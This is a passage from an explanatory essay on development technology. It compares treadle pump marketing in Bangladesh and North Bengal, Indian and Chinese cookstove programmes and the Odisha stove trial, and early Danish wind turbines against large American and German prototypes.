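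Shah and colleagues concluded that the pump raised a household's net income by $50–500 a year, most often by around $100. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence on yields, because they had not designed the survey to measure income and inferred it from crops, yields and average prices. Buyers also differed from their neighbours in land and enterprise, which could have raised their harvests even without the pump. A smaller survey asked 100 buyers in Nepal to recall their income before and after buying the pump. About 40% had gained $70 or less a year, another 40% between $70 and $110, and the rest more than $110. Polak's figure for Bangladesh, that a fifth of buyers earned an extra $500 a year, looks high beside these results.

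Users complained of aches, cramps and boredom, but Shah and colleagues found no serious harm to health. They estimated that less ambitious buyers earned 1.5 to 2.5 times the local wage for their extra work. That is a good return for a family with spare labour and little paid work, but it gets worse as wages rise.

### Who paid for the selling

Rangpur Dinajpur Rural Service first sold the pump at half price and employed about 200 extension workers to promote it. By 1984 it was selling 7,000 a year. IDE started that year with Canadian aid and a different product, the rower pump, which the user works with a rowing motion. In 1986 the Bangladesh Tobacco Company gave its contract farmers 75 pumps of each kind to try. The farmers strongly preferred the treadle pump, so IDE switched to it.

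According to Polak's *Building a Better Mousetrap is Only the Beginning* (2011), IDE recruited 75 small workshops to make the pumps and 3,000 village dealers to sell them at a 12% margin, and it trained 3,000 well drillers in a three-day course. Counts from around 2000 were far lower for dealers. Heierli reported 700, with 65 manufacturers and 5,000 installers, and the Water and Sanitation Program reported about 1,000 dealers. On a complete set selling for about $24, the dealer earned $3, the installer $2–6 and the manufacturer less than 50 cents.

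Many farmers could not read and had never heard of the pump, so IDE advertised with songs, rickshaw processions, plays and feature films. A touring company gave 200 performances, each to 5,000 people or more. In one film, a poor man cannot afford his daughter's dowry until he buys a treadle pump. The films cost about $25,000 each, and IDE showed them in the open air with a working pump for the audience to try.

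Heierli called this method market creation. Aid money builds up the makers, dealers and demand for a product, and users then buy it at full price. He thought small firms would not pay for the publicity, because any workshop that added its cost to the price would lose customers to cheaper copies. In Bangladesh donors therefore paid for the films, the training, much of the quality control and IDE's field staff. Farmers paid for the pump, the pipe and the drilling, including everyone's profit. Egan, in *The experiences of IDE in the mass marketing of small-scale affordable irrigation*, made "no subsidies" a guiding principle of the method, though he accepted that a charity might subsidise its own operations, a subsidy that did not show up in the price.

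Heierli estimated that donors spent about $7 million on IDE's work in Bangladesh over 15 years, or roughly $5 for each of the 1.3 million pumps. IDE worked directly with only about a quarter of the market, and counting only those sales, the cost would be about $22 a pump. The true figure probably lies in between, because IDE's films also increased its imitators' sales. Neither figure includes what Rangpur Dinajpur Rural Service spent before IDE arrived.

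Even $22 was little for a pump that earned its owner $100 a year. Heierli valued the total gain at $100 million a year, assuming a million pumps in use. Shah and colleagues thought that only 700,000 to 800,000 were working, which would reduce the gain to $70–80 million. The sales figure of 1.3 million did not come from a census. It also included replacements, so fewer families had ever bought a pump than there were sales.

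### The same pump in North Bengal

Between 1995 and 2000, IDE tried to repeat its success in three districts of North Bengal, next to Bangladesh. Van Steenbergen, who led the project that hired IDE, found that creating the market cost INR 1,100 (about $27) per pump, of which about INR 400 went on setting up suppliers and dealers and INR 700 on publicity. The pump and well cost INR 900.

| | Bangladesh | North Bengal |
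|---|---|---|
| Period | about 15 years to 2000 | five dry seasons, 1995–2000 |
| Pumps sold | about 1.3 million | about 11,500 |
| Buyer's cost, with well | $20–26 | about $22 |
| Cost of creating the market, per pump | $5–22 | about $27 |

Low sales explain much of the difference, since a film or a training course costs the same whether it sells a hundred pumps or ten thousand. IDE's trained installers had expected to sell 11,000 pumps in the second season, but total sales were about 3,650. In the third season there were more than 1,600 promotional events but only 3,100 sales. IDE had insisted on a high-quality pump from Calcutta, 600 kilometres away, and few local shops had the money to stock it. Sales fell by about half once IDE began to withdraw.

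Van Steenbergen asked whether an open subsidy would have worked better. When the state government briefly offered INR 185 off the price, more than 3,000 farmers applied, although applying cost them INR 50–60 each. The money spent on publicity would have paid for the same discount on about 45,000 pumps. But he noted that subsidies are costly to administer and attract traders who provide no after-sales service. He did not regard the project as a waste. Including what farmers spent, it irrigated land for about INR 10,000 a hectare, compared with INR 8,000 to INR 60,000 for public schemes in the region.

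Selling was expensive in Kenya too. According to Physics Today's *Kick-Starting Developing Economies With Relevant Technologies* (2003), the charity ApproTEC was helping to start about 900 small businesses a month, mostly with irrigation pumps, on a budget of about $2 million a year. That is about $185 per business, although the budget also covered design work and other tools.

### Cheap engines

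Bangladesh had banned imports of diesel engines and restricted how close together wells could be. The government lifted these rules after the floods of 1988 and the cyclones that followed, and traders brought in small, cheap engines from China and India. By 2000 a three-horsepower Chinese pump cost about $175, compared with $500 for the cheapest diesel pump in 1984.

Sales of treadle pumps kept growing for a few years after the rules changed. A survey put production at about 155,000 in 1993, but by 2000 annual sales had fallen to around 80,000. By 2020-21, Bangladesh had 1.41 million shallow wells with powered pumps, which watered 53% of its irrigated land, according to the *Minor Irrigation Survey Report 2020-21* (2022) from BADC, the state agricultural development corporation. Manual pumps of every kind, together with wells that flow under natural pressure, watered 6,752 hectares, or 0.12%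 of the irrigated land.

BADC does not count treadle pumps separately, but its figures suggest an upper limit on their number. If treadle pumps watered all of those 6,752 hectares, at 0.2 to 0.28 hectares each, there would be 24,000 to 34,000 of them. Even if each watered only 0.1 hectares, there would be fewer than 70,000. The survey may have missed some kitchen gardens, but it still implies that at least nine-tenths of the pumps working in 2000 had gone out of use.

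Most of the evidence suggests that Bangladeshi farmers outgrew the treadle pump, which means that it paid for itself and they then moved to something better. It would have failed if they had given it up before then and gone back to their old methods. Nearly all the buyers in the 1991 survey had recovered their money within a season. Xavier Rozario, whose workshop made 4,500 pumps in its best year, told Heierli that he expected sales to dry up because many of his customers could now afford diesel.

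Polak also suggested that profits from treadle pumps had paid for many of the new engines. He thought this a reasonable assumption, but nobody had followed the same families to check. Engines were getting cheaper anyway, and a farmer did not have to own one. *Uptake of scale appropriate agricultural machinery in Bangladesh* (Mottaleb, 2015) describes smallholders paying machine owners a fee for each job. Rising wages and a shortage of workers also made farmers keener on machines, according to The Financial Express' *Irrigation when machines overtake men*. In some places treadle pumps could no longer reach the water, because heavy irrigation had lowered the groundwater and no suction pump works once the water is much more than 7 metres down.

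The change made life easier but left farmers dependent on fuel. Dawn's *Bangladeshi farmers test solar irrigation as fuel costs bite* (2026) reports that about 71% of powered irrigation equipment still ran on diesel in the latest government survey, and that few farmers had adopted solar pumps.

### Was selling what mattered?

Polak wrote in *Death of Appropriate Technology II* (2010) that designing a cheap and useful tool solves only a quarter of the problem and that marketing it is the other three-quarters. A year later he put design's share at 10–20%.

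Much of what happened in Bangladesh supports him. Rangpur Dinajpur Rural Service had a good pump, a half-price offer and 200 extension workers, but sold only 7,000 pumps a year. IDE's publicity and dealers helped raise sales to about 60,000 a year by 1989. When IDE left two of its best districts in 1990, sales there fell sharply, though the Water and Sanitation Program thought poor-quality copies might also have been to blame.

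However, IDE did much worse with other products and in other places. It used many of the same methods for the rower pump, which sold about 5,000 a year around 2000. Shah and colleagues considered IDE's Indian operation more professional than the one in Bangladesh, yet India and Nepal had bought only about 200,000 treadle pumps by 2000, in a region with several times as many potential buyers. They thought IDE had offered Indian farmers too few cheap models. The pump's design and price therefore seem to have mattered more than Polak's percentages imply. Polak himself wrote in 2000 that a colleague had warned that all the promotion would fail without an outstanding product.

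If Polak was right, the treadle pump should also have outlived its aid, and in part it did. After 1989, firms that IDE did not work with made most of the pumps, and they earned enough to keep going. But donors kept paying for publicity through the 1990s, and almost no manufacturer took this over. Van Steenbergen explained that the margin on a cheap product is too small to pay for it. A dealer's 12% on a $24 pump set is about $3, which does not cover even the lowest estimate of the cost of creating the market. The same margin on a $175 diesel pump is $21, and most farmers already knew what an engine could do.

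## Improved cookstove programmes in India and China

A farmer who paid $25 for a treadle pump usually had good reason to use it. Improved cookstoves, by contrast, spread mainly through government programmes that often paid much of the price and sometimes all of it. India and China launched such programmes in the early 1980s and together installed nearly 180 million stoves. Many of the Indian stoves soon fell apart or went unused. China's programme did better, although there is less evidence of its success than its reputation suggests.

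Around 2012, about three billion people still cooked with solid fuels such as wood, dung and coal, as Barnes, Kumar and Openshaw (2012) note in *Cleaner Hearths, Better Homes*, a World Bank book on India's stoves. Most used an open fire or a simple mud hearth. An improved stove encloses the fire and may add a grate, a chimney or a second hole for another pot. Engineers measure its thermal efficiency, the share of the fuel's energy that reaches the water in a boiling test. bigEE, the Wuppertal Institute's energy efficiency website, gives 10–12% for traditional Chinese stoves and 20–25% for improved ones. Doubling the efficiency halves the wood needed for a meal if the cook uses the stove as the engineers did. Ergeneman (2003), in *Dissemination of Improved Cookstoves in Rural Areas of the Developing World*, warned that families short of wood already burn only about a third as much as families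 with plenty, because they tend the fire carefully. A new stove may save them less than a laboratory test would predict.

### Two programmes with the same aim

| | India | China |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1983 to 2002 | 1982 to about 1995 |
| Stoves installed | About 34 million | About 144 million |
| Central government spending | $32 million in all | $11.2 million, 1983–1990 |
| Who paid | The government paid up to half the price, and the poorest households often paid nothing | Households paid 84% of all costs, local and regional governments 13%, the central government 3% |
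| Who built the stoves | Self-employed workers trained by technical institutes | Households, with help from local energy companies |
| Who repaired them | Households, with little after-sales service | Households, with advice from county energy offices |
| Where | Nearly every state, with yearly targets | Counties that applied and signed a three-year contract |
| Checks on use | Occasional sample surveys | An inspection that each county had to pass |

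India's central government spent about 94 cents per stove, excluding state and village council contributions, while China's spent about 8 cents. China's local governments spent much more than its central government, but the figures conflict. bigEE puts total public spending in China at 13 cents per household, yet its cost shares imply about 45 cents and its yearly spending figures imply just over a dollar. China therefore probably spent no more public money per stove than India, or only slightly more.

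### Why India's targets produced unused stoves

From 1988 to 1992, officials in India installed an average of 19% more stoves than planned each year, but only 61% of the stoves were in working condition, according to *Cool reception to ambitious programme*, the Indian environmental magazine *Down To Earth*'s report on a survey by the National Council of Applied Economic Research. Senior officials admitted that the programme had failed and that their ministry had exaggerated its wood savings. *Improved cookstoves in rural India* (Kishore and Ramana, 2002) criticises the claimed benefits at length.

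A stove counted towards the target once a builder had installed it, whether or not anyone cooked on it. In the state of Maharashtra, the builder's fee was Rs 30 a stove, and the standard cost breakdown included nothing for return visits to repair cracks. A mud stove that lasted two years counted the same as a cement one that lasted five, and if a family replaced its mud stove under the programme, the new one counted again. India installed about two million stoves a year. If each lasted two years, only about four million could have been in use at any time, even if every family had used its stove until it broke.

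The target also gave agencies a reason to push stoves on people who had not asked for them. The council later surveyed 9,867 owners who had acquired stoves between 1996 and 2001. *Fanning the Embers* (India Environment Portal, 2003), which summarises the results, reports that 61% of owners had taken a stove because an agency persuaded them, and that most did not know its benefits.

Officials gave priority to the "backward classes", the Indian government's term for socially disadvantaged groups, who often got their stoves free. Barnes and colleagues found that in Maharashtra these stoves were the worst maintained and fell into disuse within six months. In the village of Murud, builders had left the chimney tops uncovered and sealed the gaps in the roofs badly. Families who had paid nothing could not insist on proper work, and most went back to their old stoves. Better-off households that had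 bought the same kind of stove outside the programme, at a slightly higher price, used some of them for eight or nine years. Paying may not explain all the difference, because poorer families had no other stove and wore theirs out faster.

Two surveys overstated the programme's success because they covered only stoves that still existed, not those that had crumbled. One in 1996 found 60% of improved stoves in use, and another in 2002 found 72% working. By 1996 improved stoves made up less than 7% of all stoves in rural areas, and nearly 60% of the households surveyed did not want to change from their traditional ones. A later national survey found improved stoves in only 5% of rural homes. The number of stoves delivered does not show how many are still in use, and the same is true of download counts for AI models.

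Some parts of the programme worked well. In Maharashtra the Appropriate Rural Technology Institute (ARTI), a charity based in Pune, first trained unemployed young people to build stoves, but many dropped out. It then taught traditional potters, who already made and sold stoves, the new designs and business skills. It had trained 63 potters by 2000, and some also sold stoves on the open market. When researchers visited 73 households in three districts, 63 had a working improved stove. An expert panel had picked Maharashtra's programme as one of the six best state programmes, so the national result must have been worse.

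In October 2000 the ministry switched to cement stoves with chimneys, designed to last at least five years. In 2002 the central government handed the programme over to the states and ended most national support. Down To Earth's *National programme on improved chulhas put on ice* (a chulha is a traditional Indian stove) reports that the decision surprised everyone, but Barnes and colleagues thought it predictable given the programme's mixed results.

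### What China did differently

China set a more demanding numerical target than India, but it counted stoves in use. County governments applied to join, and the agriculture ministry chose among them in eight rounds. It looked for counties that depended heavily on wood and crop waste for fuel and had officials willing to do the work. Each selected county signed a contract to finish within three years and received about 37,000 yuan ($14,000) from the central government.

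At the end of the contract, inspectors sampled at least 200 households. To pass, a county had to show that more than 90% of its households used improved stoves with a thermal efficiency above 18%. The inspectors then ran a water-boiling test on at least 30 of the sampled stoves, and 90% of those had to pass. This was fairly strict, since a county where only three-quarters of the stoves were good enough would have passed with a random sample of 30 about 4% of the time. Counties that succeeded became demonstration sites for the next applicants.

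The inspection gave county officials a reason to care whether stoves worked three years later. Households had a reason too, because they paid most of the cost. They were also expected to build and maintain their own stoves. County energy companies, with about 30,000 employees, helped with installation, while local designers adapted the national models to each area's fuel, materials and cooking habits. From about 1990 the government cut household subsidies and offered the companies tax and loan benefits instead.

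Ergeneman compared the two programmes for Eritrea's energy research centre and advised it to avoid quotas like India's and to have villages compete to take part. A 1994 World Bank paper reached the related conclusion that stove programmes work best when designers, producers and users can respond to one another.

### How good the evidence from China is

bigEE's account of China rests mainly on three studies, among them Smith, Shuhua and colleagues (1993), *One hundred million improved cookstoves in China*, and Sinton, Smith and colleagues (2004), *An assessment of programs to promote improved household stoves in China*. They agree that China reached far more homes than any other country, although the exact number is uncertain. The agriculture ministry claimed that 185 million of 236 million rural households had improved stoves by 1998, a figure that independent researchers considered somewhat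 exaggerated. Even a total well below 144 million would be several times India's.

It is harder to tell how much of this success was due to the programme. *Review of China's National Improved Stoves Programs* (Sinton, 2005) points out that the programme coincided with rising rural incomes and changes in the fuels people used. Some families would have bought better stoves anyway. The ministry also chose richer counties first, because counties had to pay a substantial part of the cost. Nobody compared them with similar counties that were left out. No conclusive figures exist for the fuel saved, either per household or in total.

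The evidence on smoke is the least encouraging. A later review by American and Chinese researchers measured the air in 396 rural homes. *Household CO and PM measured as part of a review* (2007) reports that in nearly every group of homes, particles up to 4 micrometres across alone exceeded China's indoor limit for all particles up to 10 micrometres. Many kitchens still had an unimproved stove beside the improved one, and many families had switched to coal. In one area assessed, two-thirds of the stoves had no flue to carry the smoke outside. China's programme was good at getting working stoves into homes and keeping them there for at least a few years, but it did not make the air in those homes safe.

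### The Odisha trial

In *Up in Smoke*, Hanna, Duflo and Greenstone (2016) tested how an improved stove affected the people who received it. They studied a programme run by Gram Vikas, a well-regarded charity in Odisha, one of India's poorest states. ARTI, the institute that trained Maharashtra's potters, designed the stove, which had an enclosed fire, two pot holes and a chimney and cost about $12.50. Households paid about 75 cents and supplied mud and labour. Gram Vikas trained them to use the stove and paid a local promoter in each village.

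The trial covered 2,575 households in 44 villages. A public lottery in each village chose the first third of households, which received stoves in 2006–07. Another third received theirs in 2009–10, and the rest at the end of the trial. Because the order was random, the researchers could compare otherwise similar families for up to four years.

| | First year | Third year | Fourth year, after a repair campaign |
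|---|---|---|---|
| Extra share of households with the new stove | 65 points | 44 points | 72 points |
| Extra meals a week on a clean stove in good condition, out of about 14 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Carbon monoxide in cooks' breath | 7.5% lower | No detectable change | No detectable change |

Carbon monoxide in the breath is a rough measure of how much smoke a person has inhaled. The first-year fall was small and barely statistically significant, and children's levels did not change significantly in any year. Cooks' lung function did not improve, and the researchers found no improvement in coughs, birth weight, infant deaths or other health measures. Of 30 health estimates, three were statistically significant by a loose standard, about as many as chance would produce, and all three indicated worse health.

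The stoves did not save fuel either. Families offered a stove used 0.05 kilograms more wood per meal than the comparison group, which used about 3.4 kilograms, a difference too small to be meaningful. They spent no less time cooking and about half an hour more a year on repairs. Even so, 89% of owners said they would recommend the stove and most believed it burned less wood, though the researchers suspected that many were being polite.

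Laboratory results carry over to homes only if families have the stove, keep it in good repair, cook on it regularly and use it correctly. In Odisha, each of these conditions failed for some families. Over the whole trial, offering a stove raised the share of households with one in good condition by only 36 percentage points. About 40% of those owners admitted that they did not clean or use it as instructed. The instructions included covering the second hole when it was empty, to keep smoke out of the kitchen. Families also kept their old stoves and cooked most meals on them. If the new stove had halved the wood needed for each meal cooked on it, as China's efficiency figures imply, three extra meals out of 14 would have saved about 0.4 kilograms per meal on average. The trial was precise enough to rule out a saving that large, though it could have missed a saving half that size.

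Better upkeep might have helped, but there was little sign of this in the fourth year, when repairs brought use back above its first-year level without a measurable fall in smoke, although the estimate is imprecise. An earlier trial in Guatemala suggests that close supervision can reduce exposure. It used stoves costing $100–150, and fieldworkers inspected them every week and arranged repairs. Women's exposure to carbon monoxide fell by about 60%, but their lung function did not improve and the evidence on children's pneumonia was mixed. Hanna and colleagues suggested that smoke may have to fall much further before health improves, and that a chimney only moves it outdoors, where the neighbours breathe it.

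The trial tested one inexpensive model on very poor families, and newer stoves burn more cleanly. The families also paid a much smaller share of the cost than Chinese families had, which may have made them take less care of the stoves. In an earlier version of the paper, Hanna and colleagues attributed the poor results to how little households valued the stoves.

### New targets and bottled gas

By 2010, few of the more than 100 national stove programmes had delivered the expected results, according to *Clean Cooking* (2021), a research review. In September 2010 Hillary Clinton, then US Secretary of State, announced the Global Alliance for Clean Cookstoves, which aimed to get clean stoves and fuels into 100 million homes by 2020. India started a new national programme soon afterwards. China promised in 2014 to provide 40 million clean stoves by 2020, according to the IEA's *China's clean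 cooking projects*.

This target counted homes that adopted a stove, which is closer to measuring use than counting installations, but it did not specify how long a family had to keep using the stove. The alliance also said that stoves could halve childhood pneumonia. Hanna and colleagues replied that the Guatemalan trial, the main evidence for this claim, had ruled out an effect that large. Donors' timetables made such optimism easy, because most earlier trials had lasted 18 months or less. If the Odisha researchers had stopped after a year, they would have projected that the early fall in smoke would last for years.

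J-PAL, a research network specialising in randomised trials, reviewed eight later trials of various stoves and found little effect on health, smoke or fuel use. It recommended testing ways to help people switch to gas or electricity before spending more on the same types of stove. In 2021 *Clean Cooking* still described adoption as very slow, despite heavy subsidies.

Bottled gas was an alternative to improved stoves. It burns cleanly and leaves no chimney to sweep or wood to collect. In a 1996 survey that Barnes and colleagues cite, rural Indian women who cooked with gas spent 2.3 hours a day cooking, against 2.8 for those without it. This was despite gas users coming from better-off homes, where women usually cooked for longer. In China, household use of wood and other biomass has fallen by about 6% a year since 2010 as gas and electricity have largely replaced it, according to energydata.info's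 *Five Year Plan*.

India's Ujjwala scheme gives poor households gas connections. The Down To Earth report *Ujjwala scheme* found that most women preferred gas, but many struggled to afford or get refills, and some kept cooking on the old stove. Counting connections can therefore mislead, like counting stoves, and the number of refills is a better guide to gas use. When CEEW, a Delhi research institute, surveyed about 2,200 people, a cylinder cost about Rs 803, or Rs 503 with the scheme's subsidy. In the survey, 80% said they would cook only with gas if a cylinder cost Rs 400.

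## Small Danish wind turbines and the large state-funded prototypes

Denmark subsidised small wind turbines, but buyers had to choose a tested model and recovered their money only if it produced electricity. Indian officials, by contrast, counted a subsidised stove as a success once a builder had installed it. Carpenters and farm-machinery firms made the first of these Danish turbines in the 1970s. Sovacool and Sawin's *Creating Technological Momentum* reports that Danish manufacturers had supplied 45% of the world's wind capacity by 1990. In the same years, the United States and Germany paid large engineering companies to build giant turbines, and almost nothing from those programmes reached the market.

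Both approaches were responses to the oil embargo of 1973. A turbine's power depends on the area its blades sweep and on the cube of the wind speed. Doubling the rotor's diameter quadruples the area, and a taller tower reaches stronger winds. But doubling the diameter of the same design also makes the blades about eight times as heavy. Large turbines therefore looked attractive in theory but were hard to build.

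### Growian and the American prototypes

The US Department of Energy and NASA expected heavy industry to make wind turbines and electricity utilities to buy them. Utilities were used to power stations of 100 to 1,000 megawatts (MW), so the agencies went almost straight to machines of 2 MW or more, hoping for economies of scale. They hired General Electric, Boeing and other aerospace contractors. General Electric's turbine, the Mod-1, stood on a ridge in North Carolina, where its low-frequency noise disturbed people in the valleys below. NASA had noticed the same problem on an earlier test turbine but had not corrected it. A Californian utility bought a Boeing Mod-2, which was fit to run only 37% of the time. The utility eventually felled it with explosives because dismantling it would have cost too much.

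The German research ministry turned to Ulrich Hütter, an engineer who had built a successful 34-metre turbine in the 1950s. Hütter advised an 80-metre rotor with a generator of only 1 MW. The contractor, MAN, built a 100-metre, 3 MW turbine called Growian, short for "large wind turbine" in German, with nearly nine times the swept area of his earlier machine. According to *Visible winds* (Hesse, 2021), it cost DM 90 million and ran for 418.8 hours between 1983 and 1987, which is about DM 215,000 an hour. The designers had planned for 12 million kilowatt-hours a year, according to Gipe's *Growian I and II*. Even if it had always run at full power, the turbine would have produced only about 1.3 million in total in those 418.8 hours.

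One of Growian's partners, the utility RWE, had joined expecting it to fail. An RWE board member told the press that the failure would show that wind power did not work in a large electricity system. Gipe quotes a writer who accuses the utilities of sabotage. Hesse thinks the failure was probably not intended at first, although opponents later made use of it. Hesse's view seems more likely, since American contractors with no motive to fail did little better.

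*An overview of the history of wind turbine development* (Gipe and Möllerström, 2022) compiles the running hours of the large turbines of the period. For comparison, a year has 8,760 hours.

| Turbine | Builder or sponsor | Year | Rotor diameter | Capacity | Hours run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mod-1, US | General Electric | 1979 | 61 m | 2,000 kW | None recorded |
| Growian, Germany | MAN | 1983 | 100 m | 3,000 kW | 420 |
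| Mod-2, California | Boeing | 1982 | 91 m | 2,500 kW | 8,658 |
| Mod-5b, US | Boeing | 1987 | 98 m | 3,200 kW | 20,561 |
| Nibe B, Denmark | Danish state programme | 1980 | 40 m | 630 kW | 29,400 |
| Tjæreborg, Denmark | The utility Elsam | 1988 | 61 m | 2,000 kW | 44,000 |
| Tvind, Denmark | A school | 1978 | 54 m | 1,000 kW | 103,000 |

Each large prototype needed custom parts and special service equipment, so a fault stopped all output and took a long time to fix. Fifty-five Danish turbines of 55 kilowatts (kW) each had about the same total capacity as Growian. If one broke, the other 54 kept running, and the manufacturer could correct the fault before building the next one.

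Denmark's government also paid for large prototypes. They ran for longer than the American and German ones, but the commercial industry did not grow out of them. Karnøe (2012), in *How disruptive is wind power?*, judged that Denmark's arrangements for large turbines had done poorly compared with those for small ones.

The Tvind turbine suggests that size alone does not explain the problems of the large prototypes. Students, teachers and volunteers at a school in western Jutland built it between 1975 and 1978, and for a time it was the largest in the world. Its main shaft came from a ship and its gearbox from a Swedish copper mine. It cost less than a tenth as much as the turbine at Tjæreborg, although volunteers did much of the work. The builders designed it for 2 MW, but the school ran it at 1 MW, and it was still running in 2021. Gipe, who tells this story, has long campaigned for community-owned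 wind power, but the turbine's running hours support his account.

### How the Danish machines improved

Danish builders started with a design that had already worked. In the 1950s the engineer Johannes Juul built a 200 kW turbine at Gedser for a Danish utility. It had three blades on the windward side of the tower, and if the rotor spun too fast, the blade tips turned sideways and slowed it down. The turbine ran until 1967 and was still standing when oil prices rose.

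Christian Riisager, a carpenter, copied its layout on a much smaller scale, with wooden blades. In 1975 he connected his turbine to the grid without permission and, as the story goes, ran his electricity meter backwards. He sold two 22 kW machines the following year. By 1979 Denmark had 24 working turbines, and Riisager had made three-quarters of them.

The Tvind School developed better blades. Its designers borrowed Hütter's method of fixing a fibreglass blade to the hub by wrapping continuous strands around the bolt holes. They used it on both their giant turbine and a small one, and let other people use the design. Erik Grove-Nielsen, a young entrepreneur, bought the school's mould for the small blades and began selling ready-made blades in 1977. Within four years, 20 manufacturers were using his design. The gearboxes, generators and brakes were ordinary industrial parts that suppliers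 already made in bulk for other customers. A workshop could therefore assemble a few dozen turbines a year without a factory for the parts, which kept the minimum efficient scale low.

In the autumn of 1978, two turbines with Grove-Nielsen's blades spun out of control and destroyed themselves. Their builders had left out Juul's movable tips. Grove-Nielsen stopped production until he had a version in which a spring held the tip in place and centrifugal force released it, and he was supplying replacement blades that winter. Turbines of that size were cheap enough for builders to learn from a failure, and the fix spread quickly because so many firms bought the same blades.

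Turbine owners helped make faults public. Gipe's *European Experience* describes how they formed an association in 1978 that demanded fail-safe brakes and made manufacturers honour their guarantees. From 1979 the association collected monthly output figures for every turbine in the country, according to *Hybridization of Electric Utility Regimes* (Heymann and Nielsen, 2013). The magazine *Naturlig Energi* published each machine's production and failures, so farmers could compare models before buying and manufacturers could hardly hide a bad one.

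The state added a more formal check by opening a test station at Risø, the national laboratory, in 1978 and authorising it the next year to certify turbines. Buyers could claim the investment subsidy only for a model that Risø had approved. Risø's engineers also gave manufacturers technical help. The Netherlands set up a test station in 1981, but its manufacturers got no advice on how to improve their machines. *A Comparative Assessment of Wind Turbine Innovation and Diffusion Policies* (Neij and Andersen, 2012) judges the Dutch station less successful.

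The subsidy began in 1979 at 30% of the turbine's cost. The state paid it to the buyer, and according to the Indian Institute of Science's *Wind Power*, this did more to start a market than other countries' subsidies had. Sovacool and Sawin add that owners had to report each year on how their turbines performed. As costs fell, the government cut the rate to 10% by 1988 and ended the subsidy in 1989.

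Owners earned back the rest by selling power. From 1976 the government required utilities to buy it, at first for a low price. Utilities and owners later negotiated agreements, and when these broke down in 1992 the government fixed the price at 85% of what households paid for electricity. During the 1990s Danish banks lent 60–80% of the cost of a turbine for 10 to 12 years. Small producers could therefore borrow for a turbine and count on a buyer. These conditions would explain much of their success under Frances Stewart's account of the appropriate technology movement.

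With sales assured, firms could improve their machines a little at a time. Vestas, which made farm equipment, bought a design from a local machine shop and by 1981 was producing a turbine with a 15-metre rotor. Bonus, which had made irrigation equipment, increased the capacity of its turbines from 22 kW to 30 kW and then 55 kW. The largest Danish commercial turbines grew from 55 kW in 1981 to nearly 500 kW about a decade later. According to UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, better rotors, taller towers and better manufacturing almost doubled the energy produced per kilowatt of capacity over the same period.

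Working on a small scale was not enough without this support. West German enthusiasts published more than 40 manuals for home-made turbines, but Hesse finds in *Windwerkerei* that they had less success than the Danes. The German research ministry also tested turbines of about 10 kW on the island of Pellworm, mainly for export to developing countries, and gave up after four years. In Pennsylvania, Terry Mehrkam built 12-metre turbines in his backyard, also without a way to stop the rotor from running too fast. Several ran out of control, but he did not change the design, and he died trying to stop one.

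### What Denmark and the United States spent

Sovacool and Sawin report that the American government spent twenty times as much as Denmark on wind power research between 1975 and 1988. Neij and Andersen also give a ratio of more than twenty, and put research spending up to 1990 at €47 million in Denmark and €227 million in Germany. Herman, in *Wind Energy Innovation Systems*, gives $486 million for the United States and $53 million for Denmark between 1974 and 1992, which is about nine times as much. The periods largely overlap, so the studies probably differ because they counted different programmes or converted old prices differently. Garud and Karnøe, in *Bricolage versus breakthrough*, report that three-quarters of the $486 million went to contractors working on large turbines.

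The American population was nearly fifty times Denmark's. On either ratio, Denmark spent more on research per resident, so its programme cost little in total but was a serious commitment for a country of five million people. Both governments also spent money to create a market, about $900 million in the United States and $150 million in Denmark by Herman's figures.

### The Californian boom

Most of the American money for market support went to California. In the early 1980s, a federal tax credit covered 25% of the cost of a wind project and a state credit covered another 25%. The state's regulators had caught the utilities colluding to avoid an order to develop renewable energy, and made them offer independent producers standard contracts at fixed prices. More than 95% of the world's new wind turbines between 1981 and 1985 were installed in California. By the end of the decade, the state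 had nearly 11,000 turbines, over 4,600 of them Danish.

The credits depended on how much an investor spent, whether or not the turbine worked. On a $100,000 turbine that never ran, an investor in California would have lost at most $50,000, and less after deducting depreciation from taxable income. A Danish buyer in 1979 would have lost $70,000 after the subsidy. Herman quotes a description of the American investors as doctors and dentists, many of whom "never saw a wind turbine". The investors had some reason to care about output, since they also sold power, but the company that designed the turbine often heard little from the people who ran it.

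According to figures cited by Neij and Andersen, only 38% of American-made turbines worked properly in 1985, compared with 98% of Danish ones. Tax rules cannot fully explain the gap, because owners of Danish turbines in California got the same credits. The Danish turbines were more reliable because their makers had been correcting faults at home since the late 1970s, while American firms had to design machines in a hurry to meet the rush of demand. The American designs were also lighter, with about half as much material for the same swept area. Many of their designers came from aerospace, where an aircraft gets hours of maintenance for every hour it flies, but a wind turbine has to run for months with almost none.

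The federal credit ended in 1985 and California cut its own to 10%. Orders collapsed the following year, and most American manufacturers closed. US Windpower survived until 1996, when it failed with over 4,000 turbines running in California. Danish manufacturers suffered too, and Bonus was one of the few to avoid bankruptcy. But the industry still had customers at home, where the utilities had agreed with the government in 1985 to install 100 MW of wind power by 1990. The Californian market had depended on two tax credits, much as the American appropriate technology programmes had each depended on one federal sponsor.

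American taxpayers also paid for much of Denmark's success. Danish turbines made up about 700 MW of California's 1,500 MW of wind capacity in 1985, seven times what Danish utilities had just agreed to install at home. Without those exports, Danish manufacturers would probably have grown much more slowly and might not have reached 45% of world capacity by 1990. A country copying Denmark's subsidies today could not count on a similar boom abroad.

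### Whether science was decisive

Hendry and Harborne (2011), in *Changing the view of wind power development*, think that accounts of the Danish industry overstate the role of tinkering. They argue that the contest between practical experience and scientific research was never permanently settled, and that research regained importance and was "ultimately decisive for long-term success".

The price of a Danish turbine per kilowatt fell by only 5% between 1980 and 1985, but by 50% between 1980 and 2000, according to Neij and Andersen. The cost of the electricity fell by 70% over those twenty years. Most of the saving therefore came after the workshop period, although much of it was due to larger machines and longer production runs as well as research. Learning from breakages also became too expensive as turbines grew. A firm could afford to lose a 22 kW rotor in a storm, but losing a 3 MW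 one might ruin it, so Danish manufacturers relied more and more on calculation and testing.

Science also mattered at the beginning. The crucial method of attaching the blades came from Hütter, and engineers from Risø and the Danish Technical University advised the Tvind School. But the teams behind Growian and the Mod turbines had far more scientific expertise than any Danish workshop, and their projects still failed. Karnøe (1990) notes in *Technological innovation and industrial organization in the danish wind industry* that projects directed from above by scientists failed in Denmark too. Research seems to have helped most once engineers could study the faults of hundreds of working turbines. Hendry and Harborne's argument therefore explains how Denmark kept its lead better than how it gained it.

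### Large turbines and local owners

The Danish machines won by becoming as large as the prototypes they had beaten. Gipe and Möllerström give typical sizes of commercial turbines:

| Period | Rotor diameter | Swept area | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1980s | 15 m | 180 m² | 65 kW |
| Late 1980s | 25 m | 500 m² | 250 kW |
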